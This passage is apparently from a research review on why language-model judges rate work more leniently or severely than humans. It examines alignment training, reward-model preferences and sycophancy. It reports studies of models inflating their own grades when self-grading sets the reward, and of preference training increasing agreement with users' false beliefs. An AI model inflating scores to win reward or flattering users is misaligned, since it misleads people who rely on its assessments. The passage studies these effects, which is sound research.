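The best evidence on how the human raters' standards affect the judges' offsets comes from the two sets of chat replies, which people and models rated for how engaging they were, using identical wording. On PersonaChat, where the human raters gave the top level 59.4% of the time, the judges' offsets were between −0.73 and −1.03. On Topical-Chat, where they gave it 34.7% of the time, the offsets were between −0.01 and −0.31. The judges therefore looked more severe on the dataset that people rated more generously. PersonaChat's replies may have been more engaging, but in that case the judges'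 ratings failed to reflect the difference.

Human raters often share a standard that the rubric doesn't state. The learners were in grades 8 to 12, and the trained raters who scored their essays may have judged grammar by what such pupils can usually do. The models had only the level descriptions and a note that the top level means "native-like facility". Unwritten standards can also make a judge look lenient. One criterion for the Topical-Chat replies asked only whether a reply was understandable. Jev, a commercial classifier that returns probabilities rather than text, accepted 90.3% of the replies, but the human raters accepted 68.1%, apparently because they also failed replies that contradicted themselves.

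A severe judge is sometimes right. Two of three crowd workers rated an answer "entirely accurate" although it claimed that LED televisions use light-emitting diodes to create images. DeepSeek marked it down, explaining that LED televisions are LCD televisions with LED backlighting. Rao and Callison-Burch inferred the judges' standards from the errors the judges made and did not test them experimentally, so their account remains a hypothesis.

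Human raters' leniency can also vary within a study. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge*, the language model was the most lenient scorer, but in the second task the human raters' leniency varied more than the model's from one teaching scenario to another. A gap between model and human scores measured on one scenario might therefore not hold for the next.

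On the learners' essays, the judges came closest to the human raters on cohesion, with offsets between −0.52 and −0.62. The rubric for cohesion names things a reader can look for, such as transitional words. On grammar, where the levels are phrases like "some errors" and "many errors", the offsets were between −0.99 and −1.95. This suggests that concrete descriptions help, but *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) found nearly the reverse on graduate students' essays in a second language. The models in that study came relatively close to human scores on grammar and vocabulary but were consistently more than one point away on the use of connectors. They also agreed with each other more than with the human raters, which limits what a panel of models could correct.

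The counselling rubric, with its default score of 3, might also have kept Gemini 3 from inflating its ratings. The merchant rubric has no default score and describes a 9 or 10 for writing quality only as "polished". Nobody has swapped the two rubrics to test whether the leniency depends on the rubric.

**Reference answers.** Judges can still mark inaccurately when they have a reference answer to check against. All nine models in the clinical study had one, yet their agreement with the physicians ranged from 69.2% to 87.8%. The trivia judges described earlier also had reference answers but accepted most under-specified responses. Under the German rubric, judges must reject such responses. If the right answer is vitamin K, for example, "fat-soluble vitamins" is wrong because it is too general. A rule like this may matter as much as the reference answer, but the study did not test the models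 without either one.

**The author's identity.** Telling the merchant judges which model had written each text barely changed their average offset, which was +0.46 with the names and +0.43 without them. The judges might still have recognized their own style, and models often favour their own outputs. But model judges probably don't favour machine-written text in general, because the judges in the table underrated the AI assistants' replies as well as the learners' essays.

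Newer models may be stricter raters, but two cases are not enough to establish this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the Brazilian essays much lower scores than version 4.5 did, and GPT-5.4 was the only one of five judges that was not lenient on the Arabic benchmark described earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro was lenient on the merchant texts, Gemini 3 was close to the human raters on counselling, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was severe on essays, but these results are weaker evidence of a trend because the three models rated different things. Many of the programming-feedback judges discussed in the previous section accepted almost everything, which may reflect an older generation of models or just the difficulty of finding the errors.

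### What the mixed results mean for preference training

Developers rarely publish the details, but they probably used some form of preference training on most of the assistant models in these studies. If that training raised every rating by a large amount and other factors mattered little, the models would be lenient on essays too, but they are not. The strong version of the RLHF account, in which preference-trained models inflate all scores, is therefore wrong.

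Weaker versions of the claim that training with human feedback inflates scores could still be true. The effect could be small compared with the differences between human standards, which can shift the offset between model and human scores by more than half a level even when the criterion's wording stays the same. It could appear mainly in conversation, when a user seems to want good news, and hardly at all when a model fills in a rubric. It could also depend on the developer, since some training recipes may reward generous assessments and others caution.

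Wang and colleagues speculate that RLHF which penalizes overconfidence brought GPT-5.1's ratings close to the experts'. For Claude, they point to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to criticize and revise its own answers. If they are right, preference training can make a judge stricter. However, they had no earlier version of either model to compare, so their data fit this explanation no better than many others.

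Training on graded examples might matter more than either. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Perplexity's Decider, an open classifier made by fine-tuning a language model on more than 600,000 examples, many from existing labelled datasets. On the learners' essays, its offset against the unrounded human ratings was −0.23, compared with −1.01 for Jev. Rao and Callison-Burch have no explanation for the difference, and Jev's training data are not public.

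Preference training may have raised ratings even in models that are still severe. A model that now rates essays one level too low may have rated them two levels too low before preference training, in which case the training would have made its ratings more accurate.

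## Ratings before and after alignment training

If preference training makes judges more generous, a model should rate the same work higher after that training than before. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from four pairs of models, each made up of a base model with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the instruction-following version its developer released with it. The models were Google's Gemma, Mistral 7B, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2, all from 2023 or 2024.

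Sato and colleagues call all the training between the two versions "alignment". They wanted to know whether it causes score concentration (which they call "numerical bias"), the overuse of a few scores regardless of the input. Their results give only indirect evidence about leniency, which they did not set out to measure.

### Scores that bunch around 8

The models judged 1,000 machine translations in each of seven language pairs, without a correct translation to compare them with. They also judged corrections to ungrammatical English and Japanese sentences, and the difficulty of particular words in nine languages. The prompt asked only for a score from 0 to 9. Sato and colleagues sampled ten answers per item, discarded any that weren't numbers, replaced numbers outside the range with 0 or 9, and averaged the results.

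The base models' scores varied widely. The aligned models' translation scores piled up around 8 for most language pairs, although the human scores followed a different pattern for each pair. The most extreme case was translation from English into German:

| Model | Kurtosis, base | Kurtosis, aligned | Correlation with human scores, base | Correlation with human scores, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
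| Gemma | 0.27 | 128.17 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Mistral | 0.41 | 52.92 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 | 2.53 | 21.05 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.53 | 21.05 or 4.21 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The paper's main results give 21.05 for the aligned Qwen model, but two later tables give 4.21. The 21.05 looks like a copying error, since it is also Llama's figure.

Kurtosis is a measure of a distribution's shape:

kurtosis = (average fourth power of the distance from the mean) / (variance squared) − 3

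A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. Suppose a judge scores 100 translations and gives 98 of them an 8, one a 7 and one a 9. The variance is 0.02, and so is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, so the kurtosis is 0.02 / 0.02² − 3 = 47. If the judge instead gives each score from 0 to 9 ten times, the kurtosis is −1.2.

A judge that gives 98 threes, one 2 and one 4 also has a kurtosis of 47, even though its average is five points lower. Gemma's kurtosis of 128.17 therefore shows that its scores bunch together, but not that they are too high. For comparison, the human scores for the German translations had a kurtosis of 1.48.

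Scores can also bunch together without producing high kurtosis. If a judge gives half of all items an 8 and spreads the rest evenly from 0 to 7, it uses 8 eight times as often as any other score, yet the kurtosis is about −0.8. This may explain some of the paper's less consistent results. Kurtosis rose after alignment in all 12 comparisons on grammar corrections and in 30 of 36 on word difficulty, but in only 15 of 28 on translation. Those 15 were all seven language pairs for Gemma, five for Mistral, two for Llama and one for Qwen. Sato and colleagues nevertheless describe the aligned models' scores as heavily concentrated in five of the seven pairs.

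The exceptions are translations from Nepali and Sinhala into English, for which the aligned models' score distributions differed from one another and did not cluster at one value. Sato and colleagues suggest that this is because alignment data contain less Nepali and Sinhala than English, German or Chinese. Their results on word difficulty fit this explanation poorly, since kurtosis rose after alignment for all four models on Sinhala words, in Llama's case from 2.22 to 18.41. The models' scores for those words were almost unrelated to the human scores, so the models may have given a default score to text they could barely process.

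Despite the bunching of scores, alignment usually made the models better judges. Their correlation with human scores rose in 65 of the 76 comparisons across the three tasks. On translations from Romanian, for example, Mistral's correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.66. The correlation fell in four translation comparisons, all involving Gemma.

### Is 8 too high?

Sato and colleagues plot the distributions of the human and model scores but do not report their averages, so the published figures do not give the average difference between the two. On a scale from 0 to 9, a judge that gives nearly everything an 8 is lenient if people average 6 and slightly severe if they average 8.5.

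The kurtosis of the human scores is only weak evidence of whether the models score too high, because it doesn't determine the average. For translations from Estonian it is −1.24, close to the value for evenly spread scores. If those scores cover the whole scale, they average about 4.5, and a judge that mostly gives 8s is far too generous. But scores spread evenly between 6 and 9 would have almost the same kurtosis and a much higher average. The human scores differ between language pairs, while the aligned models' scores look much alike, so a cluster at 8 is probably too high for at least some pairs.

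Bunching affects the slope more clearly, pushing it towards zero. Like judge B in the earlier example, the aligned Gemma overrates the worst items relative to the best, whatever its average.

Model scores can also cluster below human scores. In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026), most judge models gave most items in one task a 3, although the most common human score was the maximum of 4.

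Some of the bunching that Sato and colleagues found is unlikely to come from kindness. In the word-difficulty task, a high score means only that a word is hard and benefits nobody, yet kurtosis still rose in most comparisons. A model's range of scores therefore seems to narrow even when there is nobody to please, though a preference for high marks could still help determine where the scores cluster when the model rates someone's work.

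### Random scores from base models

Even if the averages were available, a rise after alignment would not by itself show that a model had become more lenient. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that the base models may look unbiased because they follow instructions poorly and produce random scores. Their procedure would make such randomness hard to detect, because averages of ten random numbers from 0 to 9 form a near bell curve around 4.5, with a kurtosis of about −0.1. Many of the base models' kurtosis values are close to that.

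The change in a model's average rating measures a change in generosity only if the model could do the task both before and after training. Suppose people give a set of good translations an average of 7. A base model that answers at random has an offset of −2.5, and the aligned model, which gives 8s, has an offset of +1. The average rating has risen by 3.5 points, but 2.5 of those would have come from learning to do the task. If the translations were poor and people gave them an average of 2, a model that learned to judge them accurately would lower its ratings.

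On Romanian translations, scores from Qwen's base model had a correlation of 0.74 with human scores, close to the aligned version's 0.78, so comparing the two models' average scores would be informative. Mistral's base model had correlations of 0.04 to 0.30 on translation, so its average score would mean much less.

The way the answers were cleaned could also distort a comparison of averages. If a base model ignored the scale and wrote "85", the procedure recorded a 9. Base models probably give out-of-range answers more often than aligned ones, which could make them look more generous than they are.

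*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned judges on rubric criteria, and counted a judge's ratings only if the judge reliably scored real items above scrambled text. It concluded that the difference between the two kinds of judge reflected "the creation of a judge" as well as anything else the training had taught, and that no such comparison at those model sizes could separate the two effects.

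### Attempts to spread the scores out

Sato and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the aligned models' bunching, using the German translations and the English grammar corrections.

The simplest attempted fix was to raise the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words or numbers more random. Across the tested values, from 0.4 to 1.3, higher temperatures reduced the bunching of scores, especially in the models where it was strongest, but did not reliably make the scores more accurate. The best correlations came at 1.0 for Gemma and at the original 0.7 for the other three models.

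They then tried calibration, which gives each sampled score a weight equal to how often people use that score divided by how often the model does. Suppose a model gives an 8 three times as often as people do and a 5 half as often. Each 8 then gets a weight of one third and each 5 a weight of two. If the model's ten samples for an item are eight 8s and two 5s, calibration lowers their average from 7.4 to 6.2. If all ten are 8s, the average stays at 8 because there is no other score to give more weight to.

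Calibration lowered the kurtosis of all four models' ratings on the German translations, with Mistral's falling from 52.9 to 3.4. It slightly improved the correlations of Llama and Qwen, which were already the highest, and worsened those of Gemma and Mistral. On the grammar corrections, it bunched Gemma's and Qwen's ratings more tightly and reduced Llama's correlation from 0.18 to 0.02. Since the weights come from human scores, this method could in principle also reduce leniency, but the paper reports only kurtosis and correlation.

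Sato and colleagues found the third method, changing the scale in the prompt, the most promising. On grammar corrections, a scale from 1 to 5 reduced kurtosis for all four models and raised the correlation for three. On the German translations, a scale from 1 to 100 raised Gemma's correlation from 0.08 to 0.14, still less than half its base model's correlation on the original scale. No scale was best for every model and task, so a user would need human scores to choose one.

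If preference training made a model judge translations more favourably, its scores should stay about as high relative to the scale when the scale changes from 0–9 to 1–5. If training made the model favour the number 8, the inflation might disappear on the 1–5 scale, which has no 8. The published kurtosis values can't distinguish these cases because they don't show where on each scale the scores clustered.

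### Which stage of training?

"Alignment" in these comparisons covers SFT, any preference training and whatever else the developer did. Sato and colleagues note that the developers do not disclose all their methods and data. They considered aligning base models on their own but found it too expensive. Their results therefore compare two released versions of a model, and preference training is only one possible cause of any difference.

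Open pipelines allow a finer comparison because the developer publishes a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each stage of training. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the later training of OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, consists of SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) used two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, to judge very short stories. They tested OLMo 2 at all four points, from base to final model, and Zephyr at three (base, SFT and DPO). They showed each judge two stories and recorded the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as the next token, so that they didn't have to rely on a base model to follow instructions and write a well-formed answer.

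First they checked that the judges could tell a story from a copy with its words in random order. Asked which text was "better", every checkpoint preferred the intact story in at least 88% of pairs. Base models can therefore make at least crude judgments if the question suits them. Asked which text was "more creative", the checkpoints gave very different results:

| Judge | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
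|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 95% | 47% | 47% | 48% |
| Zephyr | 88% | 13% | 40% | same as DPO |

The figures are the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the intact story. In both families, this share fell sharply after SFT. DPO left it unchanged in OLMo 2 and partly restored it in Zephyr. Someone who compared only the base and final models might have wrongly attributed the drop to preference training.

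The judges' other tendencies did not follow one pattern. In creativity ratings, OLMo 2 developed most of its preference for longer stories during SFT, while Zephyr's grew mainly during DPO. Nik Khah and Bahreini set out to test whether training teaches judges to prefer predictable writing, but found no clear shift toward this preference at any stage.

The study's design can't detect leniency, because a judge that becomes more lenient toward both stories by the same amount still picks the same one. The researchers also planned to test Tülu 3, another open family of models, but did not.

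Two other studies of post-training concern judgment but not ratings. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) built reward models from the checkpoints of an open pipeline. The gains in accuracy came from SFT, and reward models built from later checkpoints did worse than those built from the SFT checkpoint. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) found that language models give a source more weight when it describes a plausible method, even if its statistics are impossible. Post-training reinforced this tendency in the pipelines they examined.

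Nobody seems to have asked successive checkpoints of one open pipeline to score the same third-party work numerically and then compared the scores with human ones. The second half of the question, how much preference training adds after SFT, therefore has no direct answer.

### Agreement with users at each stage

There is more evidence on how sycophancy changes across training stages, but it concerns what models tell users about the users' own views or conduct, which may differ from how models rate a stranger's essay.

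In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on the checkpoints of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. The tests measured whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, agrees with a user's stated opinions, and flatters people who ask for advice. In all nine combinations of model and test, the score after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

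*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found a much larger effect in one of the same models, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, whose rate of agreement with users more than doubled after DPO. The two studies must have measured rather different things, because Yang and colleagues' scores for this model were already above 60% on every test after SFT and could not have doubled. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, also found a marked rise at the DPO stage in a larger model, OLMo 3.1 32B. When the user had already settled on an option, the model answered yes more often, by 19 percentage points before DPO and by 42 after it.

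Preference training can make a model more agreeable, but how much depends heavily on the test. Even a large rise in agreement at the DPO stage would not show that human preferences caused it. OLMo 3's DPO data include 125,000 pairs in which a large model wrote the preferred response and a much smaller one wrote the rejected response, and another 125,000 pairs that a GPT model judged. No person compared the responses in either kind. Training on the first kind alone produced more agreement with users than training on the second alone.

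Preference training also influences the SFT stage indirectly. Yang and colleagues point out that much of the SFT data in these pipelines came from commercial models that had already gone through preference training. If those models were generous or flattering, a new model could learn the habit by imitating them before its own preference training began.

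## How a preference in the reward becomes a higher rating

Suppose a reward model gives more reward to assessments with higher numbers. How much this raises a judge's ratings depends on the size of the preference, the strength of the KL penalty, and how much the judge's ratings varied before training.

### The policy that training aims for

Take a single prompt, such as a request to rate an essay. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives the response y, π(y) the probability that the model in training gives it, r(y) the reward for it, and β the coefficient of the KL penalty. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

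(average of r under π) − β × KL(π, π₀)

KL(π, π₀) is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves this. Solving the formula for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the quantity to be maximized cancels π₀ and leaves β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). β log Z doesn't depend on π, and KL(π, π*) reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*.

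*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) identifies π* as the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics. It notes that control theorists derived π* in the 2000s and that researchers working on language models later largely rediscovered it.

Each extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to the others by exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 55 when β is 0.25. A response that the starting model would never give stays impossible, whatever its reward.

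Now let s(y) be the score stated in the response y. Training to the optimum changes the average score by exactly

Cov(s, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance, Cov, is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means, taken here over the starting model's responses. When β is large compared with the differences in reward, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β after subtracting a constant from all rewards, and the change is approximately

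Cov(s, r) / β

Ratings therefore rise if the starting model's responses that give higher ratings also tend to earn higher rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved both results for any bounded feature of a response. Their β is 1/β here. They used the results to study agreement with users' false beliefs, not ratings, so applying the formulas to ratings is an extension of their work.

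### A judge that starts between 5 and 9

Suppose a model is equally likely to rate an essay 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, and the reward rises by 0.5 for each extra point, whatever the essay's quality.

| Score | Reward | Probability before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 20% | 5.8% | under 0.1% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 20% | 9.6% | 0.2% |
| 7 | 1.0 | 20% | 15.8% | 1.6% |
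| 8 | 1.5 | 20% | 26.0% | 11.7% |
| 9 | 2.0 | 20% | 42.9% | 86.5% |
| Average score | | 7 | 7.91 | 8.84 |

The starting scores have a variance of 2, so their covariance with the reward is 0.5 × 2 = 1. With β = 1, the approximation gives an average of 8.0, close to the exact 7.91. With β = 0.25, it gives 11, which is above the top of the scale. The exact average is only 8.84 because the ratings concentrate at 9.

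Strong training can thus produce score concentration as well as leniency. But concentration is weak evidence of a preference for high numbers, because training can also sharpen a policy, making its most likely responses even more likely. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) separates this sharpening from the tilt towards reward.

If a model's scores hardly vary before training, the reward raises their average only slightly. If the model gives the essay a 7 in 90% of cases, a 6 in 5% and an 8 in 5%, the variance is 0.1, and the same reward with β = 1 raises the average from 7 to 7.05.

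If a program records the model's single most likely score instead of sampling one, a small preference may not change the recorded score. Suppose the starting model gives a 7 with probability 60%, an 8 with 30% and a 6 with 10%. With β = 1, the reward raises the odds of an 8 against a 7 from 0.5 to 0.82, so the program still records a 7. With β = 0.5, the odds rise to 1.36, so the program records an 8 every time.

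### A reward that also values accuracy

People who compare two assessments presumably also care whether the marks are deserved. A simple reward that combines both tendencies is

r = a × s − c × (s − q)²

Here q is the score the work deserves, a is the reward for each extra point, and c controls how fast the reward falls as the score moves away from q. The derivative with respect to s is a − 2c(s − q), so the reward peaks at

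s = q + a / (2c)

With a = 0.5 and c = 0.25, the peak is one point above the deserved score for every piece of work. A judge that always gave the score at the peak would have an offset of +1 and a slope of 1, like judge A in the earlier example.

The inflation depends on the ratio of a to c. If annotators can easily see that a mark is wrong, c is large and the inflation is small. If they find this hard to see, c might be only 0.05, and the same a would put the peak five points too high. All else being equal, leniency should therefore be worst where quality is hardest to judge. The severe essay scores described earlier don't fit this prediction well.

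The top of the scale limits the inflation. The next table uses the same a and c for a model that starts out equally likely to give any whole score from 0 to 10.

| Deserved score | Score with the highest reward | Average rating, β = 0.25 | Average rating, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| 6 | 7 | 7.00 | 6.98 |
| 8 | 9 | 8.98 | 8.63 |
| 9 | 10 | 9.71 | 9.16 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.95 | 9.50 |

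Ratings can't exceed 10, so the slope falls below 1 near the top of the scale. With β = 1 the ratings also scatter more widely around the peak, and for the best work they can scatter only downwards. The judge therefore rates work that deserves a 10 half a point too low on average, even though the reward favours high numbers. Without that preference (a = 0), the average would fall to 9.16.

### When training increases agreement

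In the case that Shapira and colleagues studied, the user holds a false belief and each response either agrees with it or corrects it. If the starting model agrees with probability p, training changes that probability by

p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

M₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing responses, and M₀ is the average over the corrections. Agreement becomes more common exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost always corrects the user, because training then has few agreeing responses to make more common.

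Weak training increases agreement when agreeing responses earn more on average than corrections. Stronger training can reduce agreement even then, because exp(r/β) gives great weight to rare responses with very high rewards. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing response earns 1, most corrections earn 0, and a few earn much more. Suppose that 10% of corrections earn 5, so that corrections average 0.5, and that the starting model agrees half the time. Agreement rises to 51% with weaker training (β = 5) but falls to 15% with stronger training (β = 1). Ratings could likewise rise under weak training and fall under stronger training if a reward model gave low rewards to most strict assessments but very high rewards to a few that were precise and well argued.

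A similar result holds for best-of-N sampling, in which a system draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the example with scores from 5 to 9, keeping the best of four responses raises the average rating from 7 to 8.43 without any training.

### From annotators' choices to a gap in the reward

The reward gap has to come from the comparisons that developers train the reward model on. For each pair of an agreeing response and a correction, let P be the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing one. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds of that choice, log(P / (1 − P)), over all such pairs. If the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model fits them perfectly, this average equals the mean reward of agreeing responses minus the mean reward of corrections.

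Annotators can therefore prefer agreement most of the time without the reward model scoring it higher on average. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing responses win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, and the remaining one in ten are so absurd that they win only 1%. Annotators then choose agreement 54% of the time, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so corrections receive a higher reward on average. Likewise, annotators might slightly prefer an 8 to a 7 but firmly reject a 10 for obviously poor work. The reward model could then give lower ratings a higher reward on average, while still rewarding an 8 more than a 7.

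Real choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry model, which requires the log-odds for A over C to equal the log-odds for A over B plus those for B over C. In another constructed case, the annotators' average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, yet the best-fitting reward model favours correction by 0.07. Shapira and colleagues prove that this reversal can't happen if the annotators' bias is large enough compared with the reward model's error in predicting their choices.

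They also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when the person choosing between the responses wrote the prompt, since someone with a false belief may like to see it confirmed.

### A penalty that cancels the gap

To stop training from increasing agreement, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief:

λ = max(0, β × log(M₁ / M₀))

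If every agreeing response earned 1 and every correction 0.5, λ would be 0.5. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, training with this penalty yields the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would have produced. To use the penalty, a developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues did not test it, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

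For ratings, the equivalent penalty would grow with the score. In the example with scores from 5 to 9, subtracting 0.5 per point cancels the preference and keeps the average at 7. But the judge may have been too lenient or too severe to begin with, and holding its average steady would preserve that error. The penalty would need human reference scores to show how much of a rise was deserved.

### Reward gaps in practice

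Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the language model's earlier answer. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections, then scored them with three public reward models of roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Corrections had the higher average reward on most prompts, but agreeing responses did on about 30% to 40%. That share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and similar for all three reward models.

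Differences in style may explain some of these gaps. To produce the agreeing responses, the researchers told a model not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, which may also have made the responses sound more confident or encouraging. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment.

They then divided the prompts by the direction of the gap and applied best-of-N sampling to responses from another model. As N grew, sycophantic answers became more common on prompts where the reward was higher for agreement and less common where it was higher for correction. This is largely to be expected, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the responses. But it does suggest that gaps measured on responses written to instruction also apply to more natural ones. A version of the second model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT version, though this compares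 only one pair of models.

Training on preference data that favours a trait doesn't always make a model show more of it. In the preference data for all three open model families that Yang and colleagues tested, the chosen responses activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones. Yet preference training raised the models' sycophancy scores in only four of the nine comparisons described earlier. The difference between chosen and rejected responses may have been too small to matter, or other features of the chosen responses may have counteracted it.

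### The direct and indirect routes to a higher rating

The reward can raise ratings directly when preference training includes requests to rate something and the reward favours responses with higher numbers. It can also raise them indirectly, if favouring praise in ordinary conversation makes the model more generous when it later acts as a judge. The formulas above cover only the direct route, because they describe the best policy only for prompts that occur in training. Whether praise carries over to judging depends on how the model generalizes, which has to be tested empirically.

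Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested an extreme version of the direct route. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to perform a task and then grade their own answers from 0 to 1. When the grade was the reward, grades for one-sentence news summaries exceeded the measured quality by about 0.92. When the models still graded themselves but the reward was the measured quality, the gap was about 0.55. When the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, the gap was only about 0.20, even with the grade as the reward.

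The experiment shows that rewarding a number can inflate it, but the amounts of inflation are hard to interpret. Africa and Ting measured a summary's quality by its overlap in wording with a reference summary, and a good summary can have little overlap. The larger surplus also partly reflects worse summaries. Llama's quality score was about 0.05 when its own grade was the reward, compared with about 0.20 when it was trained on measured quality and gave no grades. In ordinary preference training, the model doesn't set its own reward, and a stated number is only one of many features that could affect the reward.

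Ratings can also rise on training prompts even if the number itself doesn't affect the reward. Suppose half of a model's assessments are warm, with an average rating of 8, and half are cool, with an average of 6. If warmth adds one point of reward and β = 1, training makes 73% of the assessments warm and raises the average rating from 7 to 7.46. A reward for finding faults would lower ratings in the same way. A test of the reward model that changes only the number in a response would miss both effects.

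InstructGPT's prompt categories suggest that few training prompts ask for ratings. If so, the direct route may matter less than the indirect one. According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), most sycophantic praise exaggerates the quality of the user's contribution, which is similar to giving it an inflated rating. A model that learned this habit would still have to extend it from praise to numerical ratings, and from the user's work to other people's.

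*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that such habits spread automatically. The researchers compared a model's internal activations when it agreed with a false claim and when it praised the user, and found nearly unrelated directions for the two behaviours. Adding the praise direction made the model praise more but hardly changed how often it agreed, and the reverse was also true. The results were similar in models from several families. However, the praise consisted of remarks such as "You are brilliant", and the researchers did not test the scores that models give. Behaviours with separate directions can also increase together if training rewards both.

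Training on conversations can at least change how a model responds to new conversational prompts. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on about 31,000 prompts, using a language model to reward responses according to a rubric. For each of 20 values, such as empathy or supportiveness, one rubric promoted the value and another its opposite. On new prompts, models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately with the user 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for a neutral one. The gap between the opposing rubrics grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000.

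That gap does not show what a typical reward would do, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Twenty randomly chosen values produced gaps in both directions. Some rubrics also explicitly rewarded agreement. The one for social harmony rewarded responses that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong.

Their version of GRPO could also amplify a weak preference. It divides the differences between rewards for the same prompt by the rewards' standard deviation, so two responses with rewards of 5.0 and 5.1 change the model about as much as two with rewards of 2 and 8. A slight but consistent preference for warmth could therefore strongly influence training on prompts where the responses differ in little else. The evaluation measured agreement with users' claims, so it doesn't show whether the same models would also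 have given higher marks to a stranger's essay.

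## What reward models prefer when a response states a number

The example in the previous section assumed that each extra point on a rating earns 0.5 more reward. The best evidence on whether real reward models favour higher numbers concerns stated confidence, a model's numerical estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared models' stated confidence before and after preference training, tested how reward models respond to that number, and then retrained models with a changed reward.

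### Stated confidence before and after preference training

Leng and colleagues first tested four released models: an SFT version of Llama 3 8B and its PPO successor, and Tulu 2 7B and its DPO successor. Each model answered multiple-choice commonsense questions and, after each answer, stated its confidence from 0 to 10. The SFT models used a fairly wide range of scores, while their PPO and DPO successors mostly gave scores near the top. The pattern was similar on five other sets of questions.

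Both models in each pair had already gone through SFT, so this comparison, unlike Sato and colleagues' comparison of base and aligned models, is not mainly a test of whether a model can follow the instructions. But the SFT models were already overconfident. In a later test, the Llama SFT model had to answer school arithmetic problems without showing its working. It got 12% right, with a calibration error of 0.86.

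Researchers compute the calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, with more weight for larger groups. If a model states a confidence of 9 out of 10 for 100 answers and 60 of them are right, that group's gap is 0.3. Only 12% of the answers were right on that task, so an error of 0.86 means the model gave very high scores to most of its wrong answers. Preference training could have made this overconfidence only slightly worse.

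### Identical answers with different numbers

Leng and colleagues suspected that reward models favour high confidence scores. To test this, they used RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") response. They added an instruction to state a confidence from 0 to 10 that the response is "accurate or helpful", and then attached a random number to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). They tested four conditions:

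| Condition | Responses that the reward model scored |
|---|---|
| Answer only | The chosen and the rejected response, without numbers |
| Confidence reversed | The chosen response with a low number and the rejected one with a high number |
| Chosen with confidence | The chosen response with a high number and the same response with a low number |
| Rejected with confidence | The rejected response with a high number and the same response with a low number |

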